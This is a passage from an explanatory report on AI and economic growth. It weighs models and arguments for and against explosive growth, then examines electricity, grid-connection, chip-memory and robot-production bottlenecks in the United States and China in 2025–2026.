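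It is unclear how many people would move to the tasks that machines haven't taken over, since studies of trade shocks and other upheavals typically find that workers struggle to change occupation, industry or region. Clancy adds that people have been moving to the remaining tasks all along. In his example, machines take over 1% of research tasks each year, which gives each remaining task 1% more people. If discoveries also get 1% harder each year, the two effects cancel and growth stays at 2%. Freed workers speed up growth only if machines free them faster than before.

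Binder expects that by the time production has grown 20-fold, somebody will have automated the last tasks too. That may be right, but it's a forecast about technology and doesn't follow from the calculation.

### Nine arguments against explosive growth

Erdil and Besiroglu call growth explosive when world output rises by at least 30% a year. They expect it mainly because AI would turn labour into something people can make more of. Today a richer economy can buy more machines but can't quickly produce more workers. If AI does the work, people can spend extra output on more AI workers, which produce more output and more ideas.

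Erdil and Besiroglu use a simple model in which output is Y = A·K^β, where A is technology and K is everything that investment can increase, including AI workers. β measures how much output rises when K does. If β is 1, doubling K doubles output. Research raises A, although ideas get harder to find. They estimate the return to research at about 0.32, based on the study by Bloom and colleagues. In this model, growth accelerates without limit if β and the return to research add up to more than 1, so β has to exceed about 0.68.

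They then go through nine counterarguments and judge five unlikely to block explosive growth: regulation, scarce inputs, slow automation, trouble getting AI to behave as intended, and errors in the official statistics. They judge the other four very unlikely to do so: unexpectedly hard research, a preference for human-made goods, the modest effect of earlier technologies, and the laws of physics.

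These researchers think governments could delay AI but would struggle to hold it back for decades, because the gains from allowing it would be enormous and training gets cheaper every year. They compare this to England's attempt to keep the Industrial Revolution to itself. From the 1780s to the 1840s, England banned skilled workers from leaving and restricted machinery exports, but people smuggled out machines and blueprints. The comparison is better evidence about how technology spreads abroad than about whether governments will grant permits at home, because a country can have the blueprints for a factory and still refuse permission to build it.

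Erdil and Besiroglu worry more about scarce inputs. They put the chance of a new bottleneck stopping the acceleration at about 40%, judging only by how often new bottlenecks have appeared in economic history. They lower this estimate after looking at particular resources. The Earth receives about a thousand times as much energy from the Sun as people use, and towns and cities cover about 1.5% of habitable land. The acceleration would also require physical capital to grow by about 30% a year. China's output has grown by 10% a year for long periods and by about 15% at its peak, and they think AI could help double that.

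The figures for sunlight and land show that there is plenty of room for growth, but not how quickly it can be used. Unused sunshine in the Sahara doesn't help a company that is waiting for a grid connection. Whether the limits give way depends mainly on the requirement on physical capital, which no large economy has met.

Although Erdil and Besiroglu consider each of the nine obstacles unlikely to block explosive growth, they put the chance of such growth this century at only about even, assuming that AI able to do almost all human work arrives. The chance that at least one obstacle blocks growth can be high even if each is unlikely to. To use invented numbers, if five obstacles each had an independent 15% chance of blocking growth and four had a 5% chance, growth would get past all nine only 36% of the time. The real obstacles are probably linked, which improves the odds somewhat. A very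 powerful AI would find ways around many of them, while a disappointing one might run into several together. Erdil and Besiroglu also warn that they are applying growth models far outside the conditions in which economists have tested them. They consider a probability below 20% unreasonably low, but don't think anyone should be confident either way.

### A simulation with bottlenecks built in

*GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that anyone can run online. In the model, investment buys chips and AI research, the added computing power automates tasks, and the extra output pays for more investment. Tasks are complements, so the ones people still do limit how much the automated ones add to output. Users can assume one of two extremes, either that displaced workers move smoothly to the remaining tasks or that they never work again.

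Building quickly costs extra. Adding an amount I to a stock of physical capital K costs I + a·I²/(2K), where a is roughly the number of years it takes to double the stock without serious trouble. If a is two, adding 10% to the stock in a year costs a tenth more than normal, and doubling it in a year costs twice the normal price.

The model's formula for output is more generous:

Y = A·T^(1−α−μ)·K^α·F^μ.

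T is the combined output of all the tasks, K is physical capital, and F is land and other things that nobody can make more of. Here σ equals 1, so once machines can do every task, enough machine labour can raise output to any level, even if nobody builds another factory. *GATE* is therefore useful for studying how tasks that still need humans hold back growth, but it can't show whether a shortage of factories or land would limit growth.

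The developers also leave out regulation, the supply of training data and the difference between manual and cognitive work, which probably makes the results too optimistic. Leaving out technological progress outside AI has the opposite effect. The developers account for shortages of electricity and chip factories only indirectly, mostly through the rising cost of building fast.

### The case for slow growth

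The economist Tyler Cowen is optimistic about AI but expects it to raise annual growth by only about half a percentage point, which he calls very much a guess. *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (Cowen, 2025) starts from the sectors that adopt new tools slowly, such as government and universities. Because of the Baumol effect, these sectors make up a growing share of the economy. Suppose a fast and a slow sector each account for half of spending, and the elasticity of substitution between them (σ) is 0.5. If the fast sector's output grows tenfold, its share of spending falls to 9%, so further progress there adds little to GDP.

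Cowen also argues that human bottlenecks matter more as AI improves. If AI produces ten times as many good ideas for drugs, the number of new drugs still depends on how many the regulator can approve. He compares work with AI to a basketball team whose opponents keep shooting over its worst defender. Once AI is good enough, the worst performer on any team of people and AI will be a person, and improving the AI further will hardly help. This argument is convincing where a person has to stay involved, as in a court or a regulator's office, but not where a company can remove the human bottleneck by letting AI do the whole job.

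Samuel Hammond's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), published by the Foundation for American Innovation, argues that the growth models' results depend on "knife-edge" conditions. In the simplest version, where ideas don't improve, growth fades out if β is slightly below 1 and accelerates towards infinity if it is slightly above. Erdil and Besiroglu's threshold is lower, at 0.68, but it assumes that the return to research stays at 0.32. Hammond expects that return to fall towards zero without a major breakthrough. If β were 0.75, a drop in the return from 0.32 to 0.2 would stop the acceleration, because the sum of the two would fall from 1.07 to 0.95, below the required 1.

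Hammond also doubts that gains within one company or industry add up across the economy. A pizzeria may learn to make pizza more cheaply, but customers eventually want hamburgers, and the new ideas about pizza don't help much with those. He expects AI to speed up growth, perhaps dramatically, but he can't picture growth of 30% a year lasting, partly because today's institutions couldn't approve projects fast enough.

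In their debate, Clancy and Besiroglu assumed AI that could do most or all human tasks, and asked whether growth would reach ten times its usual rate for at least a decade. Besiroglu gave this a 65% chance and Clancy 10% to 20%. Clancy expects "a billion little bottlenecks", none of which would be enough to prevent such growth alone. Robots might lag behind, a crucial metal might run short, and crops would still take a season to grow. Some jobs leave no records for AI to learn from, so a robot might have to learn them as slowly as an apprentice does. Rival advertisers or political parties would also use some of the extra intelligence against each other, cancelling out its benefit.

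Besiroglu thinks a resource can hold back growth only if the economy needs it, nobody can find a substitute and nobody can increase its supply about tenfold. For slow experiments, he suggests running many at once. Suppose the battery company wants to find the highest of 1,024 temperature settings that its cells can survive, and each test takes a month. Testing one setting at a time and halving the range after each test would take ten months. Testing every setting at once would take one month, but about a thousand tests instead of ten. Running tests in parallel doesn't shorten each test, so a ten-year ageing test still takes ten years unless someone finds a reliable way to predict the result.

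Clancy replied that arguments like this are speculative, and that explosive growth needs many of them to be right. This counts against a confident forecast, but less against Besiroglu's final position that any probability between 25% and 75% is reasonable.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei is much more hopeful about AI than Cowen or Clancy, but his 2024 essay on the returns to intelligence contains a similar list of limits. The online simulator *Marginal Returns to Intelligence* presents his five factors: experiments take time, some problems need data that nobody has collected, some systems are too complex to predict, people may resist or have to stay involved, and the laws of physics set hard limits. Amodei expected AI to find ways around most of these eventually, so he and Clancy differ mainly about how long that will take.

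### Does AI research run short of computing power?

AI could get around many limits sooner if it also sped up its own development. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when this would become self-sustaining, with AI progress accelerating even if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stayed the same. They multiply three quantities:

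- how much algorithms improve for a given increase in research effort, which is about 1, since both have roughly tripled each year;
- how much research effort rises for each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score of AI ability;
- how much the index rises when algorithms improve, which is about 6.5 (a 1% improvement adds about 0.065 points).

Progress sustains itself only if each extra point raises research effort by at least 15%. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that it raises effort by about 9%. Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them four times as productive over a period when its models gained about 16 points, which works out to about 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold claim is very likely too high. But their estimate is an average over more than a year up to mid-2026, and they believe the effect has been growing.

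A shortage of computing power could slow the loop because researchers have to test their ideas. About 10% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs, and most of the rest went into experiments. If AI agents propose ten times as many ideas and the number of chips stays the same, most of the ideas will have to wait. Better judgement about which ones to test would help, but nobody knows how much. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how well researchers' work can substitute for experiments, but their results were inconclusive.

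OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power going to AI coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. The company could have used those chips for experiments, so it evidently thought more AI labour was worth having. But the share may have started very small, and experiments could become the better use of the chips as it grows.

Amdahl's law also applies to the software if AI can improve only one of a program's two essential parts. Code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect spurts of progress that may stall. They also expect AI to improve fastest at work that is easy to check, such as mathematics and programming. AI research could then speed up dramatically while construction barely changed.

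### What would settle the argument

Some of the dispute is about what to measure. Binder forecasts physical output, such as steel and robots, and deliberately doesn't convert it into GDP, which is what Cowen is talking about. Both could be right if factories multiply every few years while most spending goes on childcare, nursing and other services that still grow slowly.

Most of the rest is empirical, but GDP will be a poor guide for decades, so evidence about particular tasks will be more useful. Jones and Tonetti's slower projection will look wrong if robots can rewire old buildings for less than electricians charge by the early 2030s, and the forecast of 30% growth will look wrong if they still can't by 2040. Researchers could carefully count the tasks that machines take over each year to see whether the rate has risen above its historical 1.7%, and use employment records to find out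 how many displaced office workers move into trades that are short of people. Cognitive work's share of spending would be evidence about σ, just as computers' share of income has been.

For AI research, the best test would be for a company to give randomly chosen teams more researchers or more computing power and compare their progress. As an easier alternative, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much faster their work would go with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If twice the researchers would help almost as much as both, computing power isn't the bottleneck.

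## Is electricity or the supply of chips holding back AI computing?

If computing power is the bottleneck in AI research, faster progress requires more chips and the electricity to run them. Wider use of AI elsewhere requires them too, because every extra AI agent needs a share of a chip. In 2026 companies were short of both chips and electricity, and analysts disagreed about which shortage mattered more.

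AI runs in data centres, which can't open until they have chips, a building, cooling equipment and enough electricity on site. The chips combine logic dies, which do the calculations, with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feeds them data. Advanced packaging joins the two closely enough for the data to arrive in time. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the logic dies and does most of the packaging, while SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the memory. A shortage of dies, memory or packaging delays the whole chip, and finished chips go unused if there isn't enough power to run them.

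Companies usually describe the size of a data centre by the power it can draw. One gigawatt (GW) would supply roughly 260,000 American homes at peak demand. The world's AI data centres could draw about 30 GW at the end of 2025, close to the peak demand of New York State, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. Only about 40% of that power goes to the main AI chips, and cooling takes much of the rest.

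Demand for power grows more slowly than computing because newer chips do more computing per watt. The computing power of new chips grows 2.5-fold a year and energy efficiency improves by about 40% a year, so the electricity they need grows by a factor of about 2.5/1.4, or 1.8, each year.

Forecasts for the United States vary widely. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) extends the trend to about 100 GW of demand from AI data centres by 2030, not far below the 120 GW that all of American industry used on average in 2025. *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research firm SemiAnalysis, forecasts much more, with data centres adding 21 GW in 2026 and 84 GW in 2030 alone. BloombergNEF, an energy research company, forecasts a total of 194 GW by 2035, according to Latitude Media's *BNEF nearly doubled its forecast for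 US data center power demand*. Even the lowest of these forecasts would be a big change for the electricity industry, whose sales barely grew between 2005 and 2023.

### Why a grid connection takes years

Electricity spreads over every available path between power stations and users, so a new factory in one town can overload a line in another. Before connecting a power plant or a large user, the grid operator therefore simulates the busiest hours of the year with the newcomer added. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026) describes the steps:

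1. The developer applies and joins the interconnection queue, which is a waiting list.
2. The operator studies the effect on the whole grid and estimates the cost of any upgrades.
3. The developer decides whether to go on at that price. Almost 40% of withdrawals between 2020 and 2023 came at this point.
4. The operator works out how to connect the site physically and quotes a second price.
5. The developer signs an agreement, and the local utility builds the upgrades.

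In 2005 the median power plant got through this in less than 20 months. By 2023 it took 55.

The queues grew partly because joining them costs little. A developer looking for a good site can apply in several places, and some apply before they have any customers. Developers have withdrawn 72% of the requests made since 2000. Each withdrawal can invalidate the studies of projects behind it, because those studies assumed that the departing developer would pay for certain upgrades. In one extreme case, a restudy raised a wind farm's bill from $33.5 million to $99 million after the farm had started operating. Long waits and unpredictable bills encourage developers to file further speculative requests. Grid operators have responded by asking for larger deposits and by studying projects in groups, so that one withdrawal does less damage, but the backlog has kept growing.

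The totals are therefore inflated. Goldman Sachs estimates that 2,600 GW of American power plants and storage are waiting for a connection, more than twice what the grid has now (Mills 2026, *The AI race is hitting an energy wall*). Most of these will never be built. The queue of data centres is inflated too. About 600 GW of proposed American projects are still looking for power, while 183 GW have signed agreements with utilities (Business Report, *The US data center boom isn’t dying*). The 183 GW figure is more useful, and it is still about six times the world's AI capacity at the end of 2025.

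Faster grid-connection studies alone would not be enough to get projects built. On PJM, the largest American grid, which runs from Chicago to New Jersey, projects totalling about 57 GW have finished their studies and have an agreement or the offer of one. But Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues report that since 2020, developers there have abandoned about 24 GW of projects after signing agreements, largely because permits were refused, equipment was late or financing failed.

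Letting power plants and users connect on the condition that they switch off during the grid's busiest hours would help more. Operators design the grid for those few hours a year, so plants and users that accept this condition can often connect without waiting for upgrades. Texas connects power plants this way by default, which is a large part of why its queue moves faster than any other. Elsewhere, developers have requested the slower, guaranteed service for 87% of the capacity in the queue, because power plants without it lose the payments for being available at busy times.

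### Turbines, transformers and electricians

A gas power plant needs a turbine to drive its generator and a transformer to raise the voltage for long-distance lines. Buyers used to wait about 18 months for either, and now wait three to four years. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that the longer wait means a gas plant takes at least four years to develop, up from about two. They looked for new plants in satellite images and found too few under construction to add even 10 GW of gas power a year in 2026 or 2027.

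The United States is also adding more than 20 GW a year each of solar power and batteries, but grid operators can't count on all of it. Solar panels produce nothing on a winter evening, and a four-hour battery running at full power is empty after four hours. After allowing for this, operators gain only about 15 GW a year that they can rely on when supply is tightest. Data centres alone are adding 21 GW of demand in 2026. On these figures, the country's spare capacity runs out by 2027. PJM is already short. Its latest auction for future capacity left it with a reserve of 14.4% above expected peak demand, against a target of 20%.

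Higher demand for electricity won't bring much more supply before 2030. Rhodium Group's *The Impacts of Rising Electricity Demand from Data Centers* (2026) modelled the American grid with its actual queues and turbine shortages, and found that new power capacity by 2030 was almost the same whether data centres grew quickly or slowly. In the 2030s, extra demand does lead to more power plants. The shortage therefore looks like a delay of several years rather than a permanent limit, although that is a long time for a company whose chips go out of date in a few years.

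The grid is growing fast enough to cover data centres' average growth since 2000, but not AI demand that doubles every year. *A 'mismatch in timing'* (Arshad, 2026) reports an insurance broker's analysis that the power going to data centres has grown 19% a year since 2000, while the grid has grown only 2%. These rates alone make the grid look worse than it is, because data centres used only about 5% of its capacity in 2025. Growth of 19% would therefore take about 1% of the grid, which 2% growth can cover. But if AI uses 3% of the grid and doubles every year, it needs another 3% in the first year and 6% in the second, which is more than the grid adds.

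Data-centre builders are also short of workers. Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*, put the shortage of American data-centre construction workers at 288,000 in 2027. Electricians do about 30% of the work on site. Assembling the electrical and mechanical equipment in a factory first cuts the hours that licensed electricians spend on site by about 85%, so builders can partly substitute factory work for on-site labour.

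Analysts disagree about how much all this delays data centres. In February 2026 the research company Sightline Climate warned that up to half of the projects due worldwide that year could be late, as Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reported. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, object to a similar claim about American capacity, which they trace to a Bloomberg article that other outlets exaggerated. Goldman Sachs found that about 72% of data centres due within a year have historically opened on time, and expects about 60% of the capacity due in the next year to do so. Most of the rest will probably open late rather than be cancelled.

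### Moratoria

In a summer 2026 survey by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, 61% of American adults opposed new data centres in their area. One reason is concern about electricity bills, which has some support from a study by two Cornell University researchers. Across four American grids in 2025, data centres paid $3.12 billion of the $8.25 billion in infrastructure costs that came with their growth, Arshad reports.

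By August 2026, most states had at least one city or county moving to pause data centre construction (Aton 2026, *Coming to a county near you*). In July, New York became the first state to impose a moratorium on new large data centres. Fourteen states had proposed similar bans, and Maine's failed by one vote (Zafar 2026, *Hochul's Data Center Moratorium Lands as $130 Billion in Projects Stalled Nationwide*). On 3 November, voters voted against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures.

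Estimates of the effect differ widely. Zafar's headline figure is $130 billion of stalled projects in a single quarter. The research group Data Center Watch counted 45 projects worth $68 billion that local opposition blocked or delayed in the second quarter of 2026, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). Mills cites Goldman's count of 86 projects that developers had cancelled or significantly delayed since January, 76 of them directly because of local opposition.

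SemiAnalysis checked the moratoria project by project and found a much smaller effect. More than 300 local bans covered areas with about 21 GW of planned data centres, but were likely to delay only three projects totalling 2.3 GW, or about 6% of the 38 GW the firm expected to open in 2027. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* explains that most of the bans applied to the wrong site, permit or time to delay a project.

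These findings can be reconciled because they count different things. The dollar figures include the full value of proposals, many of which would have failed anyway, while the audit covers formal bans and leaves out projects that developers dropped after a hostile town meeting. Bans also do more harm to projects that haven't started, and Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) notes that governments now often restrict data centres before anyone has proposed one. Local opposition therefore only slightly limits what opens in 2027, but it could be a much larger constraint by 2029.

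The SemiAnalysis audit also left out a pause in Texas, where permits matter most because developers plan to build so much there. In September, Governor Greg Abbott told the state's environmental regulator to suspend data-centre permits until the grid operator had audited its queue, according to Enerdata's *Texas (US) freezes data centre permits amid grid and resource concerns* (2026). Regulators still took 35 permitting actions in the weeks after his order, according to Baddour's *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott’s Pause, Report Finds* (2026), and by mid-November they had openly resumed their reviews, as Scripps News reported in *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026). Another pause is possible because the governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, called during the campaign for a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions, according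 to Ruddock's *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (2026).

### The price of one gigawatt

Electricity is a small part of what a data centre costs, so a company that can't get it from the grid can afford to pay a lot for it elsewhere. Ostrovsky, writing for Epoch AI, concludes that operators who are prepared to pay for chips will probably be able to pay for power. Rough figures for one gigawatt show why:

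| Item | Amount for 1 GW |
|---|---|
| Data centre with its chips | more than $33 billion |
| On-site gas power plant | about $5 billion |
| A year of electricity at the household price of 16 cents per kWh | $1.4 billion |
| A year of revenue, in SemiAnalysis's best case | $100 billion |
| A year of revenue at a tenth of that | $10 billion |

Works in Progress expects the 1.2 GW Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, to cost well over $40 billion. The power plant adds about 15% to that cost. If the buildings and chips last five years, they lose about $550 million in value every month, whether or not they have electricity. Leaving them idle for nine months would therefore waste as much as the plant costs.

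Holbrook and colleagues calculate that the plant pays for itself in 20 days. They assume revenue of $100 billion a year with a gross margin of 90%, which gives about $250 million a day, or $5 billion in 20 days. But that revenue is far too high for an average gigawatt. If all 30 GW in the world earned as much, AI companies would take in $3 trillion a year, many times their actual revenue. The companies also use much of their computing power for research, which earns nothing directly. At a tenth of the revenue and the same margin, the plant still pays for itself in under seven months. A grid connection can easily take several years longer than an on-site plant, so the argument still holds.

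Companies are acting on this arithmetic by generating electricity on their own sites. This is called *behind-the-meter power* because it never passes through the meter that measures what a user takes from the public grid. Elon Musk's company xAI popularised the idea in Memphis, where its data centre could at first draw only 8 megawatts (MW), or 0.008 GW, from the grid, so the company brought in 422 MW of gas turbines. By September 2026 suppliers had binding orders for 75 GW of on-site equipment for AI, including about 20 GW from the second quarter. OpenAI's campus in Shackelford County, Texas, will run on more than 500 gas engines, and Meta has designed a campus in Ohio that will never connect to the grid.

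Data centres could also get more out of the existing grid by using less electricity when demand is highest. Ostrovsky notes that if they gave up 0.25% of their annual electricity at those times, the equivalent of switching off completely for 22 hours a year, the grid would have room for another 76 GW. They would lose far less computing time this way than by waiting years for a connection. But Ostrovsky says data centres would already be doing this if it were easy, and a sudden shutdown can interrupt a training run that uses thousands of chips at once.

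### The trouble with private power stations

Only about 3 GW of American data-centre capacity will be running on its own power by the end of 2026, compared with the 75 GW of generating capacity on order. Some of those orders will never produce electricity. Holbrook and colleagues describe speculators who buy turbines with nowhere to install them, and a growing trade in second-hand orders from failed projects.

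Financing is one obstacle, even though the plants are projected to pay for themselves quickly. Lenders want a customer with a long-term contract, customers want a believable opening date, and a developer can't give a believable date without first paying deposits on the equipment. Large technology companies can pay from their own funds, but a small developer often can't get started.

Then the plant needs an air permit. Under federal rules, a gas plant that could emit more than 250 tons a year of nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs, faces a full review with air-quality modelling and public comment, which can add years. Even with good pollution controls, a plant reaches that threshold at about 259 MW, so a one-gigawatt plant would emit nearly four times the threshold amount.

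Developers go to some trouble to avoid full air-permit review. xAI's second Memphis data centre is in Tennessee, but its power plant is just across the border in Mississippi, where officials let the turbines run for up to a year as "temporary" equipment without an air permit. Project Jupiter, a campus in New Mexico for the software company Oracle, split its plant in two and asked for an emissions limit just below 250 tons on each half. The state's environment department objected that nobody could enforce such a narrow margin. After the public sent in about 7,155 comments, the developer withdrew the applications and switched to fuel cells, which make electricity from gas without burning it and would emit about 37 tons. The New Mexico Supreme Court still halted the new permit proceedings in August 2026. In Texas, by contrast, one developer got a permit for a 560 MW fuel-cell plant in less than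 four weeks, for $900.

Project Jupiter also lacks a gas pipeline. The pipeline company was supposed to deliver gas in August 2026 but didn't yet have an approved route, and Holbrook and colleagues expect the first gas in April or May 2027. Big turbines are so scarce that the earliest factory delivery dates are after 2030. One buyer paid 16% above the original price, or 46% including all costs, to take over another buyer's earlier place in the queue. Smaller engines are easier to get, so data centres now buy many of those instead, but installing them takes electricians who are also needed at the data centre next door.

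Running a private grid is also hard. When thousands of chips start and stop together during training, demand for power changes abruptly. At xAI's first Memphis site, it swung by 10 to 20 MW several times a second, which can wear out a turbine's shaft, and the company had to add large batteries. A public grid absorbs such swings because many other machines are spinning on it, and it provides spare capacity when one fails. An off-grid site may plan to have power 99% of the time, which leaves it without power for more than three and a half days a year. Data centres traditionally aimed for about five minutes of downtime a year, but some AI companies now accept the lower reliability. Solar panels avoid air permits and pipelines, but they need batteries for the night and extra equipment to keep the private grid stable.

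On-site power generation can also harm people who live nearby. University of Tennessee researchers found that levels of nitrogen dioxide, which can aggravate lung disease, spiked in Memphis neighbourhoods near xAI's turbines. Such pollution gives local opponents another reason to object, so a company that avoids the wait for a grid connection may wait even longer for permits.

### A chip shortage that keeps moving

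The bottleneck in chip production has moved from one component to another. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) tracks how much of the world's supply of these components goes to Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, the four leading American designers of AI chips.

In late 2024 and early 2025, packaging was the bottleneck in chip supply. The four designers used nearly all of TSMC's output of CoWoS packaging, which places logic and memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring. TSMC then expanded output, and their share fell to between 80% and 85%.

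Memory became the next limit. In the second half of 2025, the same four companies took nearly all the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and its three manufacturers were effectively sold out. Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027. Newer chips make the shortage worse because each one uses more memory. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, about twice as much as the older H200.

Total spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and memory accounted for about $20 billion of the increase. Epoch AI estimates that memory's share of component cost grew from 52% at the start of 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025, while packaging's share fell from 19% to 15%. This is consistent with the bottleneck moving from packaging to memory, but it doesn't prove that memory got more expensive, since designers were also buying more of it for each chip. The estimates are also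 uncertain. If every component's cost were at the least favourable end of its range, memory's share could have been as high as 62% at the start of 2024 or as low as 54% at the end of 2025.

Prices elsewhere in the memory market are better evidence. HBM needs about three times as much silicon wafer per bit as the ordinary memory in phones and laptops, so making more of it leaves less for everything else. Chiam, Xie and Wang reported in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (March 2026) that ordinary memory had become so expensive that it was about as profitable as HBM, or more so. The price of HBM had not yet caught up because manufacturers had sold it under fixed-price contracts. Buyers who want extra HBM will probably have to pay more under new contracts for 2027.

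Advanced logic is becoming scarce as well. In 2024 and 2025 AI chips used only about 11% of the world's most advanced logic wafers, so their designers could get more by outbidding phone makers. In 2026 the main families of AI chips are moving to TSMC's 3-nanometre process. Chiam and colleagues expect AI to take just under 60% of that process's output in 2026 and 86% in 2027, which would leave little for AI chip designers to bid away from phone makers. TSMC can't expand quickly because it first has to build more cleanroom space, the dust-free halls where it makes chips, and the analysts expect it to fall short of demand for two years. TSMC was also slow to increase its investment, which did not pass its previous peak until 2025, although the AI boom began in late 2022.

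TSMC could still free some capacity by making fewer phone chips. If it moved a quarter of its 2026 smartphone wafers on this process to AI, it could make logic for about 700,000 more of Nvidia's newest Rubin chips. But those chips would need memory, which is also sold out. Likewise, TSMC has little to gain from building more packaging lines than its wafers can fill.

### Comparing the two shortages

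Prices, queues and spending on ways around a limit all suggest that chips and electricity are both scarce.

| Sign of a shortage | Electricity in the United States | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Price | PJM's bill for guaranteed capacity rose from $2.2 billion to $14.7 billion in a year | Ordinary memory prices soared, and so did margins |
| Queue | Median of 55 months for a power plant to connect, and big turbines sold out past 2030 | HBM sold out, with the shortage likely to last through 2027 |
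| Spending to get around it | Orders for 75 GW of on-site power | Customers offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines |

Electricity prices and chip rents are both ambiguous evidence. PJM's bill jumped partly because it pays for capacity based on forecasts, and some observers blame the forecasts more than actual demand. An independent monitor attributed up to a quarter of the 76% rise in wholesale prices on that grid in early 2026 to data centres. Texas relies less on forecasts and saw a much smaller increase. Chiam and colleagues found that rents for AI chips were rising even for Nvidia's Hopper chips, which are almost two generations old. But the rent also covers a building and electricity, so a high rent shows that computing is scarce without showing which input is in short supply.

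Companies are competing for memory while also paying a premium to get turbines a few years early, which suggests that they see chips as scarce now and expect electricity to be scarce by the time the turbines arrive. If electricity were much the tighter limit, they would stop competing for memory because they couldn't power the extra chips, and they wouldn't pay extra for early turbines if the main shortage were chips.

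In 2024 and 2025 the limit depended on the location. A company with a powered building might be waiting for chips, while xAI had chips in Memphis and almost no grid power. By March 2026 Chiam and colleagues judged that chips had overtaken power as the main constraint on the world's total AI computing. That seems right for 2026, because companies could get power without the grid, at a high price, but still depended on the three makers of high-bandwidth memory. From 2027 the main constraint may shift towards electricity, as American spare capacity runs out while memory and logic factories expand. Rhodium finds that electricity supply does respond in the 2030s, which is hard to reconcile with the October comment by Goldman's Jason Tofsky, reported by Mills, that "power is probably the forever bottleneck." Until 2030, much depends on how much of the 75 GW of on-site generation on order becomes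 working power stations.

Computing could keep growing even if no new electricity became available, because companies could replace old chips with newer ones, which do about 40% more work per watt each year. But growth would be much slower than it has been recently, and replacing chips so often would take even more chips.

### The United States and China

China and the United States, the two countries with the most AI computing, have nearly opposite problems. China added 429 GW of generating capacity in 2024, about ten times as much as the United States, according to an analyst quoted in Delaware Valley Journal. Wind and solar made up 83% of China's total, so the gap in reliable capacity is smaller. But China's new coal and gas plants alone added 54 GW, more than three times the reliable capacity that the United States now adds each year from all sources.

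China is short of chips instead, largely because of American export controls. In December 2024, Samsung alone shipped about 7 million stacks of HBM to Chinese customers, worth roughly $1.4 billion. That was probably more than the four American designers together spent on HBM in an average month that year. The customers seem to have been rushing to buy before new controls, which then effectively closed the Chinese market. The controls have exceptions, and Chiam and colleagues mention that Nvidia arranged packaging for H200 chips bound for China after news that the American government would grant licences.

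*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the United States had about 75% of the performance of the AI supercomputers in its dataset and China 15%. The United States thus had five times as much computing power despite its weaker grid. American companies also had more money to spend on AI, so export controls don't explain the whole gap, but a shortage of electricity hadn't kept the United States behind. China would probably gain much less than Texas from an extra gigawatt of power, but much more from an extra shipment of high-bandwidth memory. China could use its power advantage quickly if the controls ended. Otherwise, it can use that advantage only as fast as it learns to make its own advanced memory and logic chips.

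### Everyone else in the queue

AI companies can often avoid these shortages by outbidding other buyers, which moves the shortages to other industries. Phone makers get fewer wafers, laptop buyers pay more for memory, and utilities wait longer for turbines.

The largest American battery factories draw about 115 MW, so a battery company needs the same kind of grid study, transformers and electricians as a data centre. At $5 billion per gigawatt, its own power plant would cost about $575 million. An AI company earning $10 billion a year per gigawatt would take in $1.15 billion from 115 MW in its first year, twice the cost of the plant. A battery maker is unlikely to earn nearly as much from the same electricity, so it will probably wait for a grid connection.

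## How fast can factories and robots be built?

A battery company with a permit and a grid connection still needs a building, machines and workers. Capable robots could do much of the work, so forecasts of very fast growth often depend on how quickly companies could build robots and the factories that make them.

Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate for Epoch AI how many robots manufacturers made in 2025 and how quickly output has been growing:

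| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Time for output to double |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

If the trend continued, manufacturers would make about 75 million humanoid robots in 2031. Denain and Rivière don't trust this projection, because doubling is much easier from a few thousand robots than from a million, and most buyers have wanted humanoids for research or marketing. They consider four-legged robots a better guide, since companies buy those for inspection and security work. Slow growth in robotic arms, an older product, shows what can happen once a market matures.

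Humanoid robot output has kept rising in 2026. The Chinese company AgiBot alone had shipped 10,000 humanoids by April, according to the newsletter The Robot Beat (2026). But humanoids are only beginning to do useful work. Knuhtsen, Ciminelli and Rintamaki (2026) write in *China's Unitree Will Dominate Global Robotics* that G1 humanoids from Unitree, another Chinese company, are entering viable deployments only in 2026.

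### Twenty very large factories

Tesla's Shanghai car factory went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. Denain and Rivière think a robot factory in China would take six to nine months if money were not a constraint, compared with the usual 10 to 12. In most Western countries, a new factory takes two years or more. Western companies can save time by converting a car plant, as Ford did in Louisville, where switching from petrol to electric vehicles took eight to ten months.

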